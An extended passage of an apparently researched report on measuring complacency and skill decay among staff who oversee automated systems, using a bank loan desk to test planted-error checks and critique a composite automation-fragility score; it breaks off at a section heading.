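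In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also reviewed automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong advice from a decision aid or to miss a problem the aid didn't point out. Training and instructions did not prevent it, and it affected teams as well as individuals. The bank therefore shouldn't expect much from a memo telling reviewers to be careful, or assume that a second reviewer will catch what the first one missed.

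Checking everything can also do harm. Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators kept making every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

### Whether more automation means a bigger fall

Some researchers expect that the more automation normally does for people, the worse they will cope when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues from the original team later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

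The meta-analysis ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated this ranking with people's performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that every step up in automation improved performance, and −1 that every step made it worse.

| | While the automation worked | After it broke down |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments with data | +0.51 | −0.34 |
| Experiments in which automation went from analysing information to choosing an action | +0.68 | −0.90 |

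The second row suggests that people lose most when the software starts choosing for them. The −0.90 figure is uncertain, however, because it appears to come from only two experiments. The analysis also counted how many differences were statistically significant instead of measuring their size, and most participants were students.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for this trade-off with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and reported finding none. Wickens and colleagues replied that problems with the simulation and its measures made the study an improper test. Replying to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that experimental data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system.

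Neither side has tested a loan desk. But this desk's scorer selects the action on 320 applications a day, and that kind of automation did the most harm in the laboratory. The assessor therefore has reason to look for a problem there, but she can't calculate its size from these correlations.

The assessor can't detect complacency with a questionnaire about trust either. Griffiths and colleagues had found that when people trusted highly automated software more than they usually did, they responded more slowly after it failed. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* did not replicate this. It found that under the higher degree of automation, neither trust nor fatigue affected how well people took over. People who were more engaged in the task responded faster, and people with a heavier workload were less accurate. The assessor should therefore count the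 errors that reviewers catch, regardless of how much they say they trust the software.

### What happens to unused skill

A few minutes of automation seem to do no lasting harm to skill. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had software take over one of three tasks for ten minutes and then gave it back, repeating this cycle four times. People did about as well afterwards as before. If skills do decay, they probably take much longer than a laboratory session to do so.

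In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

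Bainbridge had expected physical skills to decay as well, so the result supports only part of her argument. The study had no record of how well the pilots flew before they used so much automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Still, it suggests that a test of manual work should cover more than the most visible part of the job. For example, a loan reviewer might read a payslip as fast as before but fail to notice a missing bank statement.

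Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did have figures from before the automation, in their study of four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After the introduction, the doctors used AI in some examinations but not in others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with unaided ones from the three months after it.

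| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with its help | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But this was an observational study, with no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI during the same months. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. The last row of the table shows that detection with AI was also lower than unaided detection had been before AI was introduced. Such tools usually raise detection, so something besides lost skill may have lowered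 both this rate and the later unaided rate.

Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to mark one, and so paid less attention when working without it. That lapse in attention might disappear faster than a loss of skill.

The clearest example from office work is an accounting firm described in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. After the firm stopped using software that had automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, its accountants found that they could no longer do the work properly. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the decline, because the software had kept producing the accounts. Relying on the software had made people less aware of what it was doing,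 less inclined to keep up their own knowledge and less careful in checking the results. The case shows how a firm can lose a skill without any sign in its ordinary results, but it is a single case, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills before the software arrived.

AI can also help people who are still learning. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The newer agents may have learned faster, or they may have relied on advice they couldn't have produced themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest giving less experienced workers occasional unaided tasks to find out which. The bank should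 do this with its newest reviewers, because their ordinary results could look excellent whether they are learning or relying on the AI.

### A stress test for people who use AI

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of their performance people keep when the AI advising them gets worse. It divides performance after the change by performance before it, so someone who usually gets 80% of answers right and falls to 40% has kept half her performance. This proportion is averaged over the period after the change to give a score that Liu calls functional resilience. Performance above the starting level counts as 1, so a good spell can't cancel out a bad one.

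Liu tried the method on data from five published studies with 1,074 people. In the chess study, 100 people chose moves with advice from an AI, and the quality of the advice changed after the first 20 of 30 trials. For one group, the share of correct advice fell from 80% to 20%.

| Trials | Good final choices | Share of starting performance |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20, before the change | 69.6% | 100% |
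| 21–25 | 20.8% | 30% |
| 26–30 | 32.8% | 47% |

The score is the average of the last two figures, about 0.385. Just after the change, people did about as well as they would have by copying the advice every time. They then began to adapt, but in the last five trials only about 8% of the people in the individual analysis had recovered at least 90% of their earlier performance. The choices they made before seeing the advice did not get noticeably worse, so they could apparently still play as well as before, and the loss came from how they used the advice.

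Some of the other studies mixed a few pieces of wrong advice in with the good. For those studies, Liu compared people's final answers with the ones they gave before seeing the wrong advice.

| Task | People | Right before wrong advice | Right after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% |

The trip-planning study shows why the first column matters. Across six versions of the task, the share of right final answers ranged from 20.9% to 72.1%. People who finished with low scores had mostly started with low scores, and once Liu allowed for this, the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant. The wrong advice had done little harm on average. A researcher who had only the final answers might have concluded that wrong advice does much more harm on complex tasks.

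Distrusting all advice doesn't solve complacency. In the art study, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. If a bank rewarded reviewers only for catching errors, they could start rejecting good summaries too.

In the fifth study, on logical reasoning, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance judge it more accurately, but it did not measurably help them resist wrong advice. The estimated change was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8.9 to +6.0, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible. A bank shouldn't count a training course as a success just because reviewers judge their own ability more accurately afterward.

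Liu had looked at these datasets while developing the method, so the results show that it can describe existing data, but not yet that it works on new data. In several of the studies, each person saw only about five pieces of wrong advice, too few to score an individual reviewer reliably. The method also measures how people respond to bad advice during a short experiment, so it can't show what they would forget over several years.

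### Planting errors in the summaries

The loan desk's reviewers work from summaries, so the assessor plants errors there to test how well they check the software. She copies a past application and changes one figure in the summary, turning a monthly income of £2,300 into £3,200, but leaves the payslips unchanged. She then adds the copy to the live queue, marked like the seeded cases she used earlier to test the software. A reviewer catches the error if she corrects or questions the income.

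Suppose she plants one error a day for 60 working days, and the reviewers catch 42 (70%). The true rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 80%. That estimate is precise enough to tell a careful desk from one that hardly checks, but not to compare individual reviewers.

Planting errors also changes what she is trying to measure. If the summariser normally gets 1% of summaries wrong, the reviewers see about four errors every five days, and planting one a day more than doubles that. They may become more careful than usual, so 70% is probably too high. Bainbridge also warned that raising the failure rate artificially would make operators distrust the system. Planting one error a week would disturb the work less, but reaching 60 would take more than a year. One a day for three months is a reasonable compromise. The first month's result is probably the closest to normal, although about 20 errors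 give only a rough figure.

The assessor also counts how often reviewers change a figure that was right. If reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors but also change a correct figure in one good summary out of ten, they make eight unnecessary changes a day, and some of those applicants will get the wrong decision.

To find out whether the missed errors come from complacency or lost skill, she gives the reviewers a second set of files outside the live queue and tells them that some are wrong. The set contains 60 summaries with similar errors and 60 without. If the reviewers catch 57 of the 60 errors, they have the skill and were not using it. If they catch only 43, the warning has made hardly any difference, and they probably need training.

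If complacency is the problem, changing the order of work may help more than a warning. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with 199 people in which designs that made users think harder about the AI's recommendation reduced overreliance, although users liked those designs less. At the loan desk, the reviewer could enter the income from the payslip before the summary appears. This would take time on every case, so the bank should check that reviewers can still handle 80 cases a day. It should also repeat the planted-error test afterwards, because reviewers could learn to type in any figure to get past the screen.

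### Timing unaided work and comparing it with old scores

To test for lost skill, the assessor has reviewers decide past applications from the documents alone, with no summary or score, and records how long each decision takes and whether it is right. Somebody prepares the files in advance so that access problems don't affect the times. Because of Casner's findings about pilots, the assessor also includes files with a missing document or contradictory figures, and asks what the reviewer would do next.

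Speed is easier to measure than accuracy because every review can be timed but few contain an error. If reviewers used to get 3% of decisions wrong and now get 6% wrong, the assessor would need about 750 decisions from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 20 spare cases a day, testing 750 would take nearly eight weeks. A smaller set of harder files would reveal a large drop in accuracy sooner.

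She then needs a score from before the automation. In the drill, the reviewers decided eight applications an hour by hand, while the bank's figure of 100 a day implies 12.5 an hour. Missing summaries or lost skill could explain the gap. But suppose the bank's records show that a team of the same size decided 11 an hour before the bank bought any of the software. That team had no summaries either, so the missing summaries can't explain the fall from 11 to eight.

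Other changes, such as longer applications or stricter lending rules, could still explain a difference between today's reviewers and the earlier team. The trip-planning result shows the risk of comparing scores on cases of different difficulty, so the assessor should give today's reviewers some of the same applications that the earlier team decided, along with the rules that applied then. She should also have a second reviewer check the old decisions, because the earlier team made mistakes too.

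Many firms never measured their staff's unaided work before they automated it. They can test staff today and repeat the test in six months, which will show whether skills are declining but not how much staff have already lost. If another branch still decides applications by hand, testing both branches on the same files provides the comparison group that the colonoscopy study lacked. A firm could also compare reviewers who did the job before the software with those hired since, but the first group also has more general experience, so a difference between them would not prove that the software caused it.

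| Planted errors in ordinary work | Unaided work | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch most | As good as before | Neither is evident |
| Reviewers miss many, but catch them after a warning | As good as before | Complacency |
| Reviewers miss many, even after a warning | Worse than before | Skill decay |
| Reviewers catch most | Slower or less accurate than before | Skill decay in work the software now does |

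The problem in the last row is the easiest to overlook, because the reviewers are doing their current job well. The bank would discover it only during an outage or when it had to withdraw the software.

The assessor should repeat these tests at least once a year. The RR score assumes that the risk of automation falls over time, but complacency or skill decay could make it rise. She should also repeat them after a vendor improves the summariser, because reviewers will then find fewer real errors and have less reason to keep looking.

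## Combining the five signs into one fragility score

The assessor now has a page of results for the loan desk, including 64 manual decisions a day and 14% of new forgeries caught. Managers who oversee hundreds of roles may want a single number instead, so that they can compare roles and set one limit, and the RR score is meant to provide it. A higher score means that automating the role would reduce resilience more. A role fails at 0.70 or above, and the protocol then recommends keeping people in it.

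### From five answers to one number

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues sort the five signs into three parts and add these with fixed weights:

RR = 0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × adversarial + 0.30 × correlation

Each part comes from one or two answers about the role.

- Recovery is half a figure for manual backup (0.3 if one exists, 0.7 if not) plus half a figure for downtime tolerance, which is 1 − (hours ÷ 48), or 0 above 48 hours.
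- Adversarial is 60% a figure for novel-threat detection (0.2 if the role detects novel threats, 0.8 if not) plus 40% the escalation rate.
- Correlation is the number of dependent systems divided by 5, up to a maximum of 1.

Under these rules, recovery always lies between 0.15 and 0.85, and adversarial between 0.12 and 0.88. The researchers rescale each to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting its lowest possible value and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest possible values. Correlation already runs from 0 to 1.

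The loan role in the paper has no manual backup, a 24-hour tolerance, no novel-threat detection, 20% escalation and three dependent systems.

| Part | Raw figure | Rescaled | Contribution to RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60 | (0.60 − 0.15) ÷ 0.70 = 0.64 | 0.225 |
| Adversarial | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 | (0.56 − 0.12) ÷ 0.76 = 0.58 | 0.203 |
| Correlation | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.180 |

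The total is 0.608, which the paper rounds to 0.61, so the role passes.

The paper's example of a failing role is incident triage, in which staff decide what to do first when live software breaks. It scores 0.82. The role has no manual backup, a one-hour tolerance and five dependent systems, so recovery and correlation are at or near their maximum and together contribute 0.645. The other 0.175 must come from the adversarial part. The paper doesn't give the two answers behind that part, but the arithmetic works if the role detects no novel threats and escalates about 5% of its cases. If it did detect them, it would have to escalate about 95%, which is hard to believe.

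The formula only adds and multiplies by constants, so the score reduces to a list of points. The list isn't in the paper but follows from it.

| Answer | Points added to RR |
|---|---|
| No manual backup | 0.100 |
| Downtime tolerance | 0.250 at zero hours, falling evenly to 0 at 48 hours |
| No novel-threat detection | 0.166 |
| Escalation rate | 0.018 for every 10 percentage points, up to 0.184 |
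| Dependent systems | 0.060 each, up to 0.300 |

### Changing the answers

A quick way to test such a score is to change one answer at a time and check whether the score changes as it should. The scores in this table and in the remaining tests are new calculations using the published formula, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues did not report them.

| Change to the loan role | RR | Result |
|---|---|---|
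| None | 0.61 | Passes |
| A manual backup exists | 0.51 | Passes |
| The role detects novel threats | 0.44 | Passes |
| Escalation rises from 20% to 60% | 0.68 | Passes |
| Tolerance falls from 24 hours to 12 | 0.67 | Passes |
| Tolerance falls from 24 hours to 6 | 0.701 | Fails |
| Dependent systems rise from three to five | 0.73 | Fails |

Most of these changes go in a sensible direction, but the size of some is a problem. Any manual backup lowers the score by 0.10, however poor it is. The loan desk, which managed a rate of 64 applications a day in its drill, gets the same reduction as a desk that could decide all 400 by hand or a desk that could decide only one. Even a fallback that Shelby would call fictional gets it, as long as someone has written it down and the assessor trusts the document.

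Now take a role with no backup and no downtime tolerance, where nobody would notice a novel threat, nothing is ever escalated, and three automated systems wait for the output. It scores:

0.100 + 0.250 + 0.166 + 0 + 0.180 = 0.696

It passes, despite having the worst possible answer on three of the five signs, because it never escalates a case to a person. If it escalated 3% of its cases, it would score 0.701 and fail.

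The score also behaves oddly when a role has no dependent systems. The other four signs can add up to at most 0.70, and only if the role escalates every case. So a crisis phone line with no backup and no tolerance for downtime would pass comfortably if it served people and no software needed its output.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis and found that the triage decision would stay the same if the threshold rose by 17%. They varied only the threshold, not the assessor's answers, and changing one answer is enough to reverse the decision. If the assessor answers that triage staff do detect novel threats, the role's score drops from 0.82 to 0.65 and it passes. An assessor could reasonably give this answer, because the paper describes these staff as the organisation's last line of defence when production breaks.

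### Whose ability does the threat question describe?

That reversal points to the design's most serious problem. The paper's case for keeping people is that they fail differently from AI, especially in novel or hostile situations. On that reasoning, staff who spot new kinds of fraud are the last people a bank should replace. Yet the formula subtracts 0.166 from the score of a role that detects novel threats "today", which makes the role look safer to automate.

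The sign would be right if the field described the replacement software, because a bank gives up less by automating a role if the software would notice an unfamiliar forgery. But the paper defines the field by what the role does now. An assessor who has to use the score should record both whether people in the role notice new threats and whether the software would. A single yes-or-no field can't express the worrying case, in which people notice new threats and the software doesn't.

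The backup question has a milder version of the same problem. A manual backup may exist today only because people still do the work by hand. If so, automating the role will remove it.

### Escalation, dependence and time

More escalation always raises the score, even though escalation is also a safeguard once the software is running. There is a reasonable argument for raising the score, since a role that passes on many cases probably handles many ambiguous ones, and the paper argues that AI systems tend to fail together on ambiguous cases. But suppose the loan desk's vendor lowers the confidence threshold so that 10% of applications reach the reviewers instead of 20%. RR improves from 0.608 to 0.589, but in the desk's own figures, wrong decisions rise from 1.2 to 2.0 a day, and the reviewers get half as much practice.

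The correlation part has a misleading name, because it counts dependent systems but not the causes of failure they share. Three systems on separate suppliers score 0.60, and so do three that all run on provider X. This part stops rising at five systems, so a role that feeds 50 scores the same as one that feeds five.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also propose projecting each score up to five years ahead, although their software doesn't do this yet. They assume RR will fall by 0.02 a year because they expect AI to become more reliable and manual fallbacks, "when actively maintained", to reduce dependency. But elsewhere they warn that manual fallbacks atrophy as a firm automates more of a process. None of the five answers records how reliable the AI is, so an assessor couldn't use them to check later whether it had improved.

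If the loan role's score of 0.61 falls by 0.02 a year, it will be 0.51 in five years, but if it rises by 0.02 a year, it will reach 0.71 and the role will fail.

Two recent models suggest that better AI could well increase the risk. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulates organisations whose staff check work alongside an automated checker. Each organisation funds the amount of practice and training that minimises its total costs, including the harm from missed errors.

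| Checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

With the best checker, extra human skill prevents so few errors on ordinary days that the organisation stops paying for routine practice. This is a reasonable choice because its expected costs are lower than they would be with a worse checker, but it leaves the organisation with a weak reserve of human skill. The gap between the organisations narrows to six points after ten periods because they start rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails, but a short outage would be over by then.

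The second model, in *The Institutional Window* (2026), asks what share of cases people must work themselves to keep their fallback skill from declining. It assumes that people learn from the AI failures they deal with and forget in proportion to the cases they leave to the AI:

smallest share = forgetting rate ÷ (learning rate × AI failure rate + forgetting rate)

For example, if the learning rate is ten times the forgetting rate, people need to work half of all cases when the AI fails on 10% of them, and 91% when it fails on 1%. This extreme result depends on the assumption that people learn only from failures, but loan reviewers surely learn something from ordinary files too.

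Neither model has been fitted to data from real workplaces, and Gan and Gan point out that the effect may disappear where a better tool makes expert judgement more valuable. Even so, the models make an automatic yearly discount hard to defend. The assessor should change the score only when new tests of the desk give different results.

### Where the weights come from

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty. They call the protocol a first version and say its weights, thresholds and yearly changes came from internal consensus at Santander AI Lab, without outcome data to fit them to. A study comparing the scores with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet. They think proper validation would need several institutions and at least five years of data. The values also apply only to financial services.

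They also justify the 0.70 limit by saying that damage above it has historically exceeded what firms could repair, citing two books about knowledge. But nobody had scored any past failures on this scale, so the history can't be used to find the score at which damage becomes irreparable.

The paper also warns that a firm could adjust the settings until the protocol approved whatever saved the most money. It proposes that someone sign and date every change to a weight or threshold. That would catch a manager who raised the pass mark, but it would be less useful against one who answered "yes" to the backup question on weak evidence.

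Nobody has measured whether two assessors would give the same answers for the same role. The paper mentions this about fields such as brand impact, which people rate from 1 to 5. The RR fields also leave a lot of room for judgment, though they look more objective. At the loan desk, for example, reviewers can decide 64 of 400 applications, so assessors could disagree about whether the desk has a manual backup. The desk catches 14% of new forgeries, so they could also disagree about whether it detects novel threats. Given the same evidence, one careful assessor could report 0.61 and another 0.34. If the first also learned that managers would accept only 12 hours of downtime, her figure would be 0.67. The software will calculate any of these scores correctly and reproducibly, but that doesn't help determine which one is right.

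The loan role's score depends much more on the answers than on the weights. Its three parts are 0.64, 0.58 and 0.60, so any set of weights would give a total between 0.58 and 0.64. The weights matter more for the role that scored 0.696, whose parts are 1.00, 0.47 and 0.60. Moving 0.05 of the weight from the adversarial part to recovery would raise its score to 0.72, and it would fail.

A stated weight is also a poor guide to how much an input counts. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined six well-known indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that stated and actual importance often differed widely. They give the example of a dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally when rating her staff. If the variance of publication scores is seven times that of each of the other two, publications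 account for 78% of the variance in the total. If all three vary equally but teaching and administration scores are positively correlated, those two dominate the ranking and publications matter less than the dean intended.

RR has both weaknesses. In the paper, backup and tolerance each make up half of recovery. But the backup figure ranges only from 0.3 to 0.7, while the tolerance figure ranges from 0 to 1, so tolerance can shift the final score two and a half times as far. Similarly, suppose half of a bank's roles detect novel threats, and escalation rates are spread evenly between 0% and 30%. The threat answer would then spread the scores about five times as widely as the escalation rate does, though the paper splits their weight 60 to 40.

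*Purely analytic composites* (2026) gives an algebraic method for making each input's actual contribution match its stated weight. The method would need answers for many roles, and it would not settle the harder question of what the weights should be.

### When a strength may offset a weakness

The more basic choice is whether to add the signs together at all, because in a sum a good result on one sign cancels out a bad result on another. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains when that is acceptable. It is about comparing countries, but the same reasoning applies to automated systems.

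According to the handbook, the weights in a sum are rates of exchange that fix how much of one thing makes up for a lack of another, regardless of what the people who chose them meant by "importance". In RR, a manual backup is worth 0.10 and each hour of tolerance about 0.005, so a backup makes up for 19 fewer hours of tolerance. Santander AI Lab probably didn't choose that rate deliberately.

The handbook also requires that, for a sum to be used, the rate of exchange between any two indicators must not depend on the values of the others. In its example from ecology, several acidifying pollutants together harm plants much more than their separate effects would suggest, so adding those effects underestimates the harm.

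The five signs fail a similar test because the value of a backup depends on how long the service can wait. A desk that can safely close for two weeks hardly needs a backup for an ordinary outage, while one that can't close at all needs it immediately. RR gives both desks the same 0.10. The value of a backup also depends on detection, since nobody starts manual work while the software seems to be running normally.

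Some offsets still make sense. A long downtime tolerance makes up for a slow fallback, because both concern outages, but not for failing to notice a new fraud, which doesn't stop the service. In RR, though, a 48-hour tolerance subtracts 0.250, more than the 0.166 that missing novel threats adds.

### Multiplying, or taking the worst part

One alternative is to multiply the scores. The handbook compares two countries scored on four indicators, one with 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with 6, 6, 6 and 6. Both average 6, but their geometric means, which multiply the four scores and take the fourth root, are 2.14 and 6. The lopsided country also has more reason to work on its weak points, because raising one of its 1s to 2 would improve its result by 19%, while the same one-point gain would improve the balanced country's by only 4%.

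These are strengths, and RR measures risks, so nobody should simply multiply the three parts of RR. A role with no dependent systems would have a correlation of 0 and therefore a total risk of 0, however bad everything else was. The correct version turns each part into a strength first:

risk = 1 − (1 − recovery)^0.35 × (1 − adversarial)^0.35 × (1 − correlation)^0.30

Another option is to base the score on the worst sign alone. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) does this with its own three measures: who has the authority to decide, how hard it is to override the system, and how slowly people detect a failure. The reasoning is that a single weak point may be enough to let harm through unchecked. The paper also recommends testing whether the choice of combining rule changes the results.

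For RR it changes them a lot, as three roles show.

| Role | Sum (RR) | Worst part | Product of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loan role | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| No backup, tolerance, detection or escalation; three dependent systems | 0.696 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Backup, 48-hour tolerance, detection and 5% escalation; five dependent systems | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both alternatives flag the dangerous second role, which the sum misses. But they also give the worst possible score to the third role, which is well prepared in every way except that five systems depend on it. This happens because the correlation part reaches its cap at only five systems. Either rule would need redesigned parts to be usable.

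Scoring a desk by its worst part also makes it harder for managers to track progress. If recovery is the weakest part, a desk could greatly improve its detection of new threats without changing its score.

### A minimum standard for each sign

The assessor could also set a minimum for each sign instead of computing a total. The minimums below are only examples, and the results come from the loan desk's earlier tests where she has them.

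| Sign | Possible minimum | Loan desk | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual fallback | Reviewers decide all 60 urgent applications on the first day of an outage | 52 | No |
| Downtime tolerance | Engineers restore the scorer within 16 hours in a test | Not tested | Unknown |
| Novel-threat detection | The desk catches half of planted new forgeries | 14% | No |
| Escalation rate | Fewer than 1% of the scorer's own decisions are wrong | 0.4% | Yes |
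| Dependent systems | None relies on provider X | Vendors have not answered | Unknown |

RR passes this desk at any value from 0.34 to 0.67. The table is more useful because it shows two things the desk needs to fix and two it needs to find out. The escalation row is based on the errors that escalation failed to prevent, so a desk gets no credit for a low rate alone.

Gan and Gan's second argument for minimums is that good average performance can hide poor performance in the rare event that matters. In their simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors over the long run, and the one with the worst checker misses 15.0%. During interruptions, however, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%. A rule that staff must always be able to catch at least half of errors unaided would raise the first organisation's costs by about 15%. It would not raise the second's, because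 that organisation already keeps enough skill. Firms can apply such a rule without knowing how often interruptions happen, which few have good data on.

They also suggest a better measure than yes or no for how well people can check work unaided. It is called d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and it compares the errors a person catches with the good work she wrongly questions:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good cases questioned)

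Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of planted errors but also questions 10% of good summaries. Her d′ is 2.56. Another catches only 70% but questions just 1% of good summaries, so her d′ is 2.85. The second reviewer is better at telling good summaries from bad, and if she also questioned 10% of good summaries, she should catch about 94% of the errors. A minimum based only on errors caught would have ranked the two in the wrong order. But d′ needs a lot of cases. With 100 bad summaries and 100 good ones, its margin of error is roughly 0.5, which is too wide to separate these two reviewers.

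Minimum standards have drawbacks too. Setting them takes as much judgement as setting RR's weights, and a desk that narrowly misses one fails just like a desk that misses it by a wide margin. They also can't rank two desks that both fail. Measurement error adds up across the tests. If each test wrongly fails a sound desk 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, a sound desk will fail at least one of the five tests 23% of the time. The bank should therefore retest a desk that narrowly fails before spending money on it.

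### Counting delayed cases

A last alternative replaces the abstract scale with something the managers already care about, the number of applications that an outage would delay. If the loan desk expects one three-day outage every two years, and its reviewers can decide 100 of 400 applications a day, the expected number is:

0.5 × 3 × (400 − 100) = 450 a year

The score therefore depends on how well the fallback works. Without any manual work, it would be 600 delays a year. With the capacity measured in the drill, including the slow start on the first day, it is 510, so the fallback prevents only 90 delays a year rather than the 150 expected from the bank's own figures. The managers can also use the score to compare improvements. On the bank's figures, doubling manual capacity from 100 to 200 a day would cut the total from 450 to 300. Halving the length of the outage, perhaps by keeping a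 second tested model ready, would cut it to 225.

The weakest part of the estimate is the rate of one outage every two years, which is a guess. Even if the desk has gone two years without a long outage, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 a year, which would mean 1,350 delayed applications. The estimate is therefore better for comparing improvements to one desk, where the same guess is used for each option, than for deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

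An annual average also doesn't reflect how much worse long outages are. Three half-day outages a year would delay as many applications (450 a year) as one three-day outage every two years, but nobody would have to wait more than 24 hours. The assessor can correct for this by counting only applications delayed past the downtime tolerance, or by using her estimates of lost purchases for each outage length.

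She can also count how long people wait. *ResBench* (2025), a set of tests for databases, uses the resilience triangle, which measures a disruption by the area between a performance curve and the time axis. The loan desk's backlog grows to 900 applications over three days, which adds up to about 1,350 application-days of waiting. When the software returns, it clears 720 applications almost immediately. The other 180 wait for reviewers who can work off 20 a day, which adds another 810 application-days. More than a third of the waiting happens after the outage ends.

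Silent degradation causes no delays, so it needs to be counted separately. If a fault that causes 16 wrong decisions a day occurs once every two years, and the desk takes five working days to notice it, the expected number of wrong decisions is 0.5 × 5 × 16 = 40 a year. Checking daily instead of weekly could prevent most of them, but would not change RR.

The best reason to keep the score is that an assessor can answer the five RR questions in an afternoon, while these counts take weeks of testing. For a bank with hundreds of roles, a high RR is a fair reason to test a role sooner, if the assessor checks whether the answer to the novel-threat question indicates more or less fragility. A low score is a much weaker reason not to test a role. For any role where an outage could do serious harm, the bank should set minimum standards and test them, then use the expected delays and errors to decide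 which improvement to pay for first.

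## Choosing what to keep manual and keeping it ready

The loan desk misses its minimum standards for deciding urgent applications in an outage and for catching new forgeries. More reviewers would help with the first problem but would do little for the second, because the scorer decides most forged applications without human review. The bank therefore has to choose a remedy for each weakness.

| Remedy | When it suits | Main drawback |
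|---|---|---|
| Keep the role human | Cases are few, mistakes are severe, and people notice new threats | Slow and expensive at high volume |
| Let people decide with AI help | Cases need judgement, or customers expect a person | People may follow wrong advice |
| Let AI act under supervision | Volume is high and the organisation can reverse errors | Supervisors lose practice at the work itself |
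| Add a different kind of automated backup | People are too slow, or outages could last weeks | It may share a supplier or blind spot with the main system |
| Accept the risk | The harm is small, or costs less than preventing it | Customers may bear the harm |

Most services need a mixture. At the loan desk, AI already acts under supervision on 320 applications a day, and people decide the other 80 using summaries.

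The useful remedy for the forgeries is another automated check. The reviewers catch 70% of the new forgeries they see, so the scorer would have to escalate about 71% of all new forgeries (0.5 ÷ 0.7), instead of 20%, for the bank to catch the minimum of half. A separate fraud detector might get closer to 71%, but such detectors often miss unfamiliar attacks, so the bank should test it on the planted forgeries before buying it.

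### When people are the wrong backup

Manual work can be too slow for a full backup to be worth its cost. Suppose the desk has eight reviewers on duty, each costing £250 a day, or £62,500 a year. (At 100 reviews a day, the desk's total cost matches the earlier figure of £20 a review.) In the drill, each reviewer decided about one application an hour by hand. Deciding all 400 applications a day would take 50 reviewers, so the bank would have to pay 42 more people about £2.6 million a year in total, mostly to wait for an outage.

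People may also make more mistakes than the software they replace. During an outage, deciding an application by hand is better than leaving it in the queue only if:

harm of waiting > (manual error rate − software error rate) × cost of an error

The reviewers got about 5% of decisions wrong in the drill, compared with 1% for the scorer. At £1,000 per wrong decision, the extra errors cost about £40 per application. A buyer who will lose a house at 5 pm should get a manual decision, while someone planning to buy a car next month should wait for the scorer. The drill gave only a rough error rate, and if the true rate were 25%, the extra errors would cost £240 per application.

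If the credit records themselves are corrupted, manual work is no remedy, and the desk should stop lending until it has good data.

An automated backup can be much simpler than the main system. The bank could keep a set of fixed rules on its own computers to decide the simplest half of applications, such as small loans to people with steady salaries. In an outage, the rules would handle 200 applications a day and the reviewers 64, so the backlog would grow by 136 a day instead of 336. If urgent applications are as likely to be simple as any others, the reviewers would have to decide only 30 of the 60 urgent ones. Somebody has to keep the rules up to date and test them on past applications, but that should cost far less than 42 reviewers.

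### Shelby's four tiers

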